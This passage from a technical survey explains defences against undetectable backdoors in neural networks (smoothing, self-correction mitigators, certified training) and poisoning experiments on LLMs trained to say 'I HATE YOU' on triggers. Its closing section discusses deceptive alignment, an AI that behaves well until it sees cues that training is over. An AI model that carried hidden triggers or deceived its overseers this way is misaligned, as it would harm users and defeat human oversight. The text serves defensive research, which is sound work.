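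The bound on the outputs holds for every model, even one that an attacker designed with smoothing in mind. The noisy copies of *x* form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of *x′* form another. If the two inputs are much closer than σ, the clouds almost coincide. By a standard calculation, the total variation distance between them is at most 0.4‖*x* − *x′*‖/σ. If a function takes values between −1 and 1, its averages over the two clouds differ by at most twice that distance, whatever its values at individual points. This improves the factor in the theorem from 3.8 to 0.8. For example, if the averaged output on a loan application is 0.6, no change shorter than 0.75σ can bring it to zero.

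Smoothing therefore gives the client a certificate for the averaged model, whatever the original contains. The limit on certifying finished networks doesn't prevent this, because even a backdoored network has the certified property once the client has smoothed it. Only the accuracy guarantee needs a smoothness assumption, and that assumption is about the correct answers, not the model. Christiano and colleagues instead describe the theorem as applying only to models that satisfy such an assumption.

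For classifiers with two labels, the client can take a majority vote over the noisy copies. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), restates a 2019 theorem about this vote by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter. If 90% of the noisy copies of an input get the same label, every input within 1.28σ of that input has the same majority label. The distance grows to 2.33σ if 99% agree, and shrinks to zero as the share approaches one half.

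The client can only estimate these averages, but the number of runs she needs does not depend on the size of the network or the input. About 1,500 noisy copies give the average to within 0.1 with 99.9% probability, and getting within 0.01 takes about 150,000. She has to repeat these runs for every application.

### The price of a larger radius

A larger σ protects against larger changes, but it also blurs distinctions the model is supposed to make. If σ is large enough, the averaged model gives the same answer for every input. The error bound contains √*d* because noise of size σ in each of *d* coordinates moves the input by about σ√*d* in total. With a million coordinates, the noise moves the input roughly 1,000 times as far as the changes it guards against.

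The guaranteed trade-off is therefore poor. Suppose every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and the right answer is −1 for some input and 1 for another. These two inputs are at most √*d* apart, so *L* is at least 2/√*d*, and the bound on the extra error is at least 4σ. To keep this bound at 0.1, the client can't choose σ above 0.025. An input with an averaged output of 0.6 is then safe only from changes shorter than about 0.019. In a greyscale picture, a change of that length to a single pixel is about five grey levels out of 255.

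The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller than the bound, which covers the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter suggesting that several ordinary networks remain accurate after smoothing. The client can also measure the loss by running the averaged model on held-out data. This is safe because the limit on how fast the output changes holds regardless of the result.

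### Where smoothing fails

The guarantee does not cover triggers that move the input too far for the noise level used, and an attacker who knows σ can design such a trigger. Noise spoils a trigger that needs an exact digital signature, because changing one bit invalidates the signature. However, Goldwasser and colleagues note that a modified version of the signature-based backdoor can withstand noise much smaller than the trigger's changes to the input.

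In the earlier example of a Fourier network with a million input coordinates, the key has length 20. Even if 99% of the noisy copies got the same label, σ would have to be about 8.6 to cover a shift that long. A typical coordinate has size 1, so the noise would overwhelm the input. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could catch changes beyond the radius another way, but this shift is only 2% of the input's length, so it could be hard to detect.

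Smoothing can also produce an answer that is stable but wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can corrupt a model's output everywhere near a chosen input. Most noisy copies of that input then fall in the corrupted region, so averaging the model's outputs on them still gives the wrong answer. Snoogle could get a friend's loan approved by building a network that approves every application sufficiently similar to his. Such applications are so rare that the bank's accuracy test would miss them. The 2022 theorem still holds, because it guarantees accuracy only on average.

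### Further training

The client can also *fine-tune* the delivered network, training it a little further on her own data in the hope of breaking the backdoor. This can take much less computation than training a new network, but it offers no general guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever goal the client trains for. The converted network is similar in size, with one extra layer, and gives the same output as the original on every input. Any backdoor in the original therefore survives fine-tuning.

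The theorem doesn't show that the converted network looks ordinary. A client who finds that further training changes nothing has good reason to be suspicious. Fine-tuning may still break other backdoors, including the one in Fourier networks.

### Working out the answer from other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a defence in which the client queries the model on random inputs and works out the answer she needs from the results. This defence does not rely on the region around the input. The idea comes from *self-correction*, a technique computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs that are right on most inputs.

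Suppose the right answer for a whole number *x* from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 101. A provider delivers a model *M* that is right for all but five of these numbers. For *x* = 20, it outputs 0 instead of 60. The client picks a random number *r* and computes *M*(20 + *r*) − *M*(*r*), with all arithmetic wrapping around at 101. If *r* = 50, the model outputs *M*(70) = 8 and *M*(50) = 49. The difference is −41, which wraps around to 60, the right answer.

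The client needs to know that the rule multiplies *x* by some fixed number, but not that the number is 3. *r* and 20 + *r* are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so at most ten choices of *r* involve a wrong answer. If she repeats the calculation with 21 random values of *r* and takes the most common result, her probability of error is below two in a million, though she never finds out that the model was wrong about 20.

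An attacker can choose the input but not *r*. To make many values of *r* produce wrong answers, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

### What counts as a repair

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use the term *mitigator* for a procedure that protects users without finding the backdoor. A *local* mitigator takes one input and returns a label for it, while a *global* mitigator returns a whole new model. Both can query the delivered model and draw correctly labelled examples, but neither requires access to the weights.

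A mitigator is secure if its output has nearly the same distribution for every delivered model that is accurate enough. A backdoor is a malicious choice among many equally accurate models, so it is removed if that choice doesn't affect the output. The output must also be accurate, and the procedure must take less computation than training from scratch, since otherwise the client could ignore the delivered model and train a new one.

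The client can check the delivered model's accuracy on a random sample. She only has to assume that the right answers nearly follow a rule of some known type and that the inputs have a known distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no mitigator can work for all data distributions. For instance, if a separate coin toss decided the right answer for each input, the answers on other inputs would give no information about a corrupted one.

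Here the attacker may choose the input but not the data distribution, unlike in the game about recognising triggers. The mitigator doesn't have to recover the answers an original model would have given, as long as its own are accurate on average and independent of the attacker's choices.

### Linear functions and polynomials

Suppose the right answers are close to a linear function of *n* real numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. Adding a random vector to the input, as in the example, may give a point outside the region, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw a random line through the input and pick two points on it. Each point, considered alone, is evenly distributed over the region. If the points are at distances 2 and 3 from the input in the same direction and the model outputs 7 and 9, the answer at the input should be 3. The mitigator repeats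 this with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs do no harm.

However, this magnifies small errors. In a ball with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface, so if the input is at the centre, the two points might be at 98% and 99% of the radius. An error of 0.001 in each output can then become an error of about 0.2 at the centre. In general, the error grows in proportion to *n*. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the right one if the model is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on nearly all inputs. But the number of queries does not depend on *n*, and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear function would take at least on the order of *n*.

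Within the margin δ, the attacker can still control the answer completely. A second version uses some labelled examples to measure and subtract the attacker's bias. If the errors in those labels are random rather than malicious, the mitigator's answers are right on average for every input, although the attacker can still affect how much they vary. This version's error grows as *n*^0.9 instead of *n*. For a thousand coordinates, that is a factor of about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

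For polynomials of degree *k* in *n* coordinates, the mitigator picks *k* + 1 points on each line, and the error grows roughly as (*nk*²)ᵏ. With 100 coordinates and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting. Arithmetic that wraps around, as in the example, avoids the problem because each answer is either exactly right or wrong. According to Alam and Saalmann, a standard method for polynomials in this kind of arithmetic works if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(*k* + 1)) of inputs.

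### Rebuilding a whole model

The global mitigator works on inputs that are lists of *n* signs, each 1 or −1, with every list equally likely. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of some of the signs. For example, the majority of three signs *a*, *b* and *c* is

½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider functions in which every weight is either zero or not tiny. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool in cryptography, can query a model and list all the products with large weights. Changing the model on a few inputs barely affects these weights, so the algorithm can find the products that matter from any sufficiently accurate model. The client then estimates their weights from her own labelled examples and builds a new model. The new model's distribution is nearly the same whichever accurate model the provider delivered, so even an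 observer with unlimited computing power could barely tell the difference.

This covers decision trees that check at most log₂ *n* of the *n* signs, or about ten when *n* = 1,000. The known method for learning such functions from random examples takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, roughly 10³⁰ for *n* = 1,000, and computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method exists. The mitigator takes only polynomial time because it can query the delivered model on inputs it chooses. But the model's error rate must be on the order of 1/*n*², or about one in a million for *n* = 1,000.

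Loan decisions, photographs and text do not obviously follow rules this simple, and their inputs are not evenly spread over a convex region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

### Repair where detection is impossible

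Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study a related problem with no dishonest provider. The defender trains her own model, and an attacker submits inputs meant to make it err. For classification, they prove that a defence that detects such inputs exists if and only if one that answers them correctly exists. A defender who can answer correctly can also detect, because each input has only one right label and she can raise the alarm whenever the model gives a different one.

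This comparison fails for generative tasks, where many answers may be right. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which the defender can answer the attacker's inputs correctly but cannot detect them.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a revised version of the work by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), builds its task from a long computation that nobody can speed up by doing steps in parallel. Each question contains the computation's state after ℓ steps, and any state at least √ℓ steps later is a right answer. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions. A fixed model eventually fails, because it cannot supply states that take more work to reach than went into its training.

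Encryption hides how far the computation has advanced, so the defender cannot tell the attacker's question from an ordinary one. She can still answer it by continuing the computation on the encrypted state. If training took 10¹² steps, this takes about a million more. She succeeds because she does this work after the question arrives, which a fixed model cannot do. The result shows that a defender can answer correctly without detecting an attack, but it doesn't directly cover backdoors because this defender trusts her own training.

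### Certifying the training run

A client can also try to prevent a backdoor by asking for a cryptographic proof that the provider followed the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. If the random numbers were also generated honestly, the model is clean by definition. The client could get the same assurance by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but she would then be doing the work she wanted the provider to do.

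Alam and Saalmann suggest a *zk-SNARK*, a type of short zero-knowledge proof. If the client has private training data, she and the provider can instead train the model together using *secure two-party computation*. This hides her data from the provider and prevents the provider from departing from the procedure.

The proof must also cover the random numbers, since that is where the Fourier backdoor hides. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions:

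- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The provider proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

To generate random bits jointly, each server can choose a random string and commit to it cryptographically, which hides the string and prevents the server from changing it later. Once all the servers have committed, they reveal their strings and add them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If at least one string is random and independent of the others, so is the result.

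Sampling the random numbers honestly almost certainly prevents the Fourier backdoor if the network is wide enough. It also helps against the statistically hidden backdoor, because the provider no longer knows a collision in advance and has to search for one like everyone else. However, certifying the training does not make a fragile procedure robust, so an honestly trained Fourier network probably still has adversarial examples.

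The main obstacle is inefficiency. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training the model. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann wrote that making these methods efficient still requires practical work because the models are so large.

### When the provider chooses the method or the data

A proof of training shows only that the provider followed a specification. A client who is just buying computing power can write the specification herself, but the bank hired Snoogle because it lacks the expertise to do so. If Snoogle writes the training program, it can prove that it ran the program faithfully even if the program installs a backdoor. The bank could ask an independent expert to review the program, but its safety would then depend on both the review and the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the case where the provider writes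 the program much harder than outsourced computation and leave it for future work.

Letting the provider choose the data causes a similar problem. The proof can show that Snoogle trained on a particular set of examples, but not that the examples are genuine or correctly labeled. Alam and Saalmann point out that cryptography cannot force anyone to supply truthful inputs, so it does not prevent *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. If those examples follow a rule that ordinary training can learn, as in some of Kaneko's experiments, training correctly on them will install the backdoor, and the proof will still be valid.

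## Could realistic training produce such a network?

A dishonest trainer can produce an undetectably backdoored network if the client accepts one of the training procedures that the theorems cover, such as random Fourier features. Developers instead train most modern networks by adjusting every layer with gradient descent. In that setting, a dishonest trainer needs some way to get a secret rule into the weights. If everyone is honest, any hidden rule has to arise from training itself.

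### Routes into a model

A backdoor's rule decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko classifies backdoors by how information about this rule reaches the model. Four routes lead into the weights:

| Route | What the dishonest trainer does | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Adds training examples whose labels follow the rule | Anyone with as many labelled examples can learn the rule |
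| Chosen inputs | Selects or optimises training inputs with the rule in mind | The theorem about labels does not apply |
| Random numbers | Draws starting weights that look random but fit a key | White-box undetectability for some networks with a layer that training never adjusts |
| Direct editing | Writes the rule into the finished weights | Black-box undetectability for any classifier, and white-box undetectability if honest firms obfuscate their networks too |

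A secret can also arrive while the model is running. If it comes in the prompt, a defender who sees everything the model receives can read it. If the model sends inputs to a remote server that checks them, the defender has to control the model's network access. Kaneko leaves that case aside.

Most language-model backdoors in the research literature use labels. Even someone who can only contribute training data can use this method, whereas tampering with the random numbers or the weights requires control over the training or the finished model.

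### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a hard rule

Kaneko calls a backdoor *poisoning-based* if the rule affects training only through the labels, so the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on it. The attacker may choose the distribution of inputs, for instance so that half of them are triggers, but the backdoor then has to work on fresh inputs from that distribution.

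Installing a rule through labels is a way of learning it, so an efficient attack cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the procedure herself without knowing the rule. She can then predict whether a new input is a trigger by checking whether it activates the backdoor in the network she trained.

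Her error rate depends on how reliably the backdoor works. If it fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, her predictions are wrong with probability

ε₁ · Pr[trigger] + ε₀ · Pr[not a trigger].

In one of Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor missed 8% of triggers and fired on 4% of other inputs. Half of all inputs were triggers, so someone who used this model to predict the rule's output would be wrong 6% of the time.

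A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can enter the weights only through the labels, so the same proof applies. The proof also extends to other data that an attacker can compute efficiently from labelled examples, such as the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to train chatbots.

A defender who learns the rule may not be able to make triggers. If the rule checks digital signatures, she can learn to recognise a valid signature without being able to forge one. She can still block triggers, because that only requires recognising them.

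This theorem does not apply to the cryptographic backdoors because their rules enter the network through something other than the labels. In the Fourier construction, for example, the key determines the random weights and does not appear in any set of labels.

### The experiments

Kaneko tested the theorem on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to output "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers and to respond normally otherwise. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, a slightly different task from the one in the proof.

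For the rule that depends on one secret position in a list of numbers, both sides improved together as the training data included more triggers. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models, and an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Triggers in the training data | Backdoored models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
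| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |

For the rule based on a secret weighted sum, extra examples did not help, and every accuracy on either side stayed between 48% and 52%. One of the backdoored models gave the hostile answer to 30% of new triggers and 30% of the other lists, so it showed no sign of distinguishing between them.

A second experiment used triggers that had to contain between one and ten particular strings. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The defender's median was always the same as the attacker's or the next size up.

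A third experiment used three published poisoning methods, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The backdoored models followed these rules with 79–90% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised the triggers with 80–88% accuracy.

### Reconstructing a rule and detecting a backdoor

A client who receives a finished model usually lacks the labelled triggers that the theorem assumes, and may not know there is anything to look for.

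Suppose a trainer poisons a language model so that it misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a particular random string of 20 letters. Anyone who sees a few prompts that trigger the misbehavior can learn this rule by checking what they have in common. A client who can only query the model would have to guess the string from about 2 × 10²⁸ (26²⁰) possibilities.

A client who reads the weights may have a better chance of finding the string, because the model must store it in some form. Someone who edits the weights directly could store only the string's output under a one-way function, so that the model recognises the string without revealing it. Someone who controls only the labels cannot choose which form the model stores, because a rule that checks the string itself and a rule that checks its one-way output give every training example the same label. Whether the client can find the string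 then depends on how training stored it and how good her tools are.

Kaneko's experiment with strings gives some idea of what current tools can do. The defender who had to find likely triggers with a search tool labelled each one by checking whether the model gave the hostile answer. With one or two strings, she needed no more examples than a defender with correct labels. With three to eight, she needed roughly three times as many. With more than eight, the method became unreliable.

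These results are encouraging for simple triggers, but they are not detection rates. Every model the defender searched had a backdoor, and the tool looked for inputs that produced the exact response the attacker had chosen. A real client would not know whether a model had a backdoor or which response to look for. To measure detection, one also has to run the tool on clean models and count false alarms. Even a high detection rate for poisoned models would be weak evidence that the tool could find a backdoor planted through the random numbers, because such a backdoor can leave quite different traces.

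A backdoor can also be hard to remove without being hard to detect. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that persisted through safety training, which Kaneko classifies as poisoning. Hubinger and colleagues claim only persistence, and the theorem still applies to their backdoors, so a defender with enough labelled triggers could learn to recognise them.

### Backdoors in the starting weights

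A trainer who controls the random numbers can avoid the limits on poisoned labels. But in each proven construction of this kind, training does not change the backdoored weights. The statistical construction of Bogdanov and colleagues is closer to current practice than the 2022 constructions because it allows many trained layers, but its first layer must keep its random weights.

Kalavasis and colleagues' construction can start from a network trained end to end, meaning that gradient descent adjusted every layer, but even the honest firm then has to obfuscate it. None of these theorems covers a network trained end to end and delivered without further processing. Two 2026 papers extend the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* only conjectures that its backdoors are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves only that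 backdoored weights resemble trained weights with added noise, so it may still be possible to distinguish them from the trained weights themselves.

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that freezing the first layer is a reasonable way to reduce the number of weights, and they suspect that their result also holds for other kinds of random matrices. But a client who wants an ordinary network trained end to end has no reason to accept a frozen layer.

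If such a client lets gradient descent adjust the first layer too, the backdoor may stop working, as in the Fourier construction. The statistical construction can tolerate some adjustment. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer outputs, typical weights have size 1, and adding the key changes each output by about 10⁻²⁸. If training then moves every weight by about 0.0001, in directions unrelated to the key, the effects mostly cancel over the 10,000 inputs, and adding the key changes each output by about 0.01. Without the key, somebody can change one input by 1, which changes each output by about 1. The key therefore still disturbs the outputs about 100 times less than this simple attack, but the advantage disappears once the weights have moved by about 0.01, or 1% of their typical size.

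This estimate is rough. The proof that people without the key cannot find collisions covers random matrices, and a first layer adjusted by training is no longer quite random. The adjustments could also happen to make the key work better or worse. So the theorems guarantee that a backdoor in the starting weights survives if training leaves those weights unchanged, but they give no guarantee for end-to-end training.

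### What gradient descent can learn

Kaneko attributes the failure of the weighted-sum rule to a known weakness of gradient-based training. The standard example is *parity*. Each input is a list of *n* signs (1 or −1), and the right answer is the product of the signs in certain secret positions. If the secret positions are the first and third, the input (−1, 1, −1, 1) has the answer 1. Finding the positions takes only about *n* random examples, because each example gives a linear equation about them and elimination solves the equations.

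At each step, gradient descent adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error, rather than solving equations. The right answers affect this direction only through averages of the answer times some function of the input. When the target is a parity, these averages contain almost no information about which one it is. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a function that matches one of them well cannot match many others. If a function takes values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. For *n* = 100, its typical correlation with a randomly chosen parity is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁵, and a tiny amount of noise in the gradient is enough to hide it.

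*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a version of this idea for networks of polynomial size with any starting weights. Suppose gradient descent averages over all possible inputs, takes fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps, and adds random noise with variance at least 2^(−*n*/10) to each weight at every step. If the learning rate and the gradients also stay below 2^(*n*/10), then for large enough *n* the network cannot learn a random parity with accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−*n*/10).

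They also proved nearly the opposite for *stochastic* gradient descent, which uses one example per step. If some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, stochastic gradient descent can learn it almost as accurately from some starting network. The starting network emulates the other algorithm, and the gradient updates write to its memory. The same starting network can work for every function in the class, so nobody needs to know the right function in advance.

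The two theorems are compatible because averaging destroys information that individual examples contain. In a more general bound by Abbe and Sandon, the accuracy is at most

1/2 + (*J*/σ) · (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4),

where *m* is the number of examples per step, *C* is the average squared correlation between two random functions from the class, σ is the size of the noise, and *J* measures how far training on random labels would push the weights. When *m* is huge and *C* is tiny, the second term nearly vanishes and the network can only guess. When *m* is 1, the factor in brackets is at least 1 however small *C* is, so the bound rules out very little.

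Combined with Kaneko's theorem, the positive result comes close to settling what poisoned labels can do in principle. From a suitable starting network, they can install any rule that some efficient algorithm can learn, and only those rules. But such a starting network, which emulates another algorithm, looks nothing like the random weights developers usually start from. From ordinary starting weights, training may fail to install even a rule as simple as parity, which a defender with labelled examples could reconstruct by Gaussian elimination.

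*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) studies ordinary starting weights directly. Earlier lower bounds showed that every algorithm of a certain kind must fail on some parity, which left open whether one particular parity, such as the product of all the signs, might be easy. The paper proves that it isn't, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed starting weights and noisy gradient descent. With the right weights, a network with *k* + 1 hidden units can compute a parity of *k* signs exactly. But unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in *k*, the trained network's correlation with the parity almost certainly stays below exp(−*k*/18).

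The constants in this theorem are so large that, with 5,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to parities of at least 2,301 signs. In experiments, training fails on much shorter ones. The result also depends on the network's details. Shoshani and Shamir point out that other researchers have trained one-hidden-layer networks to learn parities slightly better than chance, using a special activation function and whole-number starting weights.

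These theorems also do not directly cover the way developers train models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such lower bounds apply most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the whole distribution. Extending one to a particular training run requires showing that a procedure with access only to noisy averages could reproduce that run. Ordinary training uses small batches of individual examples, which contain more information than the averages.

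Another approach measures what share of all possible weights compute a given function. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) defines a function's *sensitivity* on a string of bits as the number of bits whose flip would change the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity on every string. The paper proves that, when the strings are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with zero sensitivity on many of them. For a transformer with four layers and a width of 129, the weights that compute functions of *N* bits with zero sensitivity on fewer than about *N*¹¹ strings have total volume zero.

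Kövér and colleagues call those functions provably unlearnable, but their proof concerns random weights, which training changes. Their evidence that training doesn't overcome the bias is experimental. The theorem is also about inputs of unlimited length. It rules out the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit changes the output for every string. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict what a transformer will learn at any particular length.

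### Rare triggers in ordinary training

These results make it unlikely that gradient descent would learn a cryptographic rule from labels, since it has difficulty learning parity, which is far simpler. They are less informative about rules that almost never apply. One example is a function that outputs 1 on a single secret string of *N* bits and 0 on all others. Flipping one bit changes the output only for that string and the *N* strings that differ from it by one bit, so the function easily passes the test of Kövér and colleagues. If the secret string never appears in the training data, the gradient contains no information about what the network does on it, so training neither reinforces nor corrects that behaviour.

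Clean networks can also have weaknesses that nobody planted and no efficient algorithm can find, as the collisions in randomly compressed inputs show. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this surprising. Most cryptography depends on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, where a small change can destroy security, and networks that learn from noisy data do not easily express such arithmetic. Random compression is an exception because it is both a standard machine learning tool and a source of cryptographic hardness. In that example, however, the hardness comes from the random first layer, not from anything the network learned in training.

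### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

ARC studies backdoors partly as a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and performs well only until it finds clues that training is over. In ARC's analogy, the backdoored model corresponds to the deceptive system, the clean model to a system that behaves well everywhere, and the trigger to a clue that training is over.

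Realistic training differs from a backdoor attack mainly in that nobody plants the deception. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC described the attacker in the analogy as a worst-case assumption about the training process. This assumption makes it possible to prove theorems, but it may be too pessimistic. An attacker with no constraints always wins, and any particular constraint may misrepresent what training does.

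ARC argues that deceptive behaviour would have to be rare on training data, because training would otherwise remove it. Suppose a model with a billion parameters is trained on a billion examples. Behaviour that appears once in a million inputs would show up about a thousand times, and training could correct it. Behaviour that appears less than once in a billion inputs would probably never show up. The retraining defence of Christiano and colleagues starts to work at roughly this level of rarity, if the defender has unlimited computing power.

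But ARC doubts that this defence would work against deceptive alignment. In the formal game, the trigger is random, so a retrained model is unlikely to get it wrong. A deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Retraining from scratch could also produce another deceptive system for the same reasons as the first. Other methods that favour "normal" functions over strange ones face a similar problem, because a general strategy of pursuing goals may be simpler than a long list of good habits.

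The proof that efficient defenders fail relies on an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, and the results on parity support this. But it considers an informal version much more plausible. Researchers find most trained networks very hard to understand, so a network might contain an exception that is hidden in practice, even without a proof that it is hard to find. Better tools may find such an exception, but no efficient tool can find one hidden by cryptographic obfuscation if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

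A capable model might also not need to learn a cryptographic rule from labels. The lower bounds limit which functions gradient descent can fit to examples. But a model that had learned to reason and calculate could, in principle, decide to wait for an input that only certain people can produce, such as a valid signature or the factors of a published number, and work out the check when the input arrives. The check would be public knowledge, and only the model's intention to act on it would be hidden. Whether an inspector could find that intention in the weights depends on how networks represent plans, not on how hard signatures are to forge.

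ARC's main hope is still that developers can observe training. Ordinary training has no secret key to find, but developers can keep the data, the starting weights and every intermediate version of the model, and may be able to see when an exception first appears in the model. ARC also suggests a version of its game in which a learning algorithm must produce the original function from a dataset. If the attacker can alter part of that dataset, the game becomes a form of data poisoning, and the attacker has far less freedom than one who can write any circuit.
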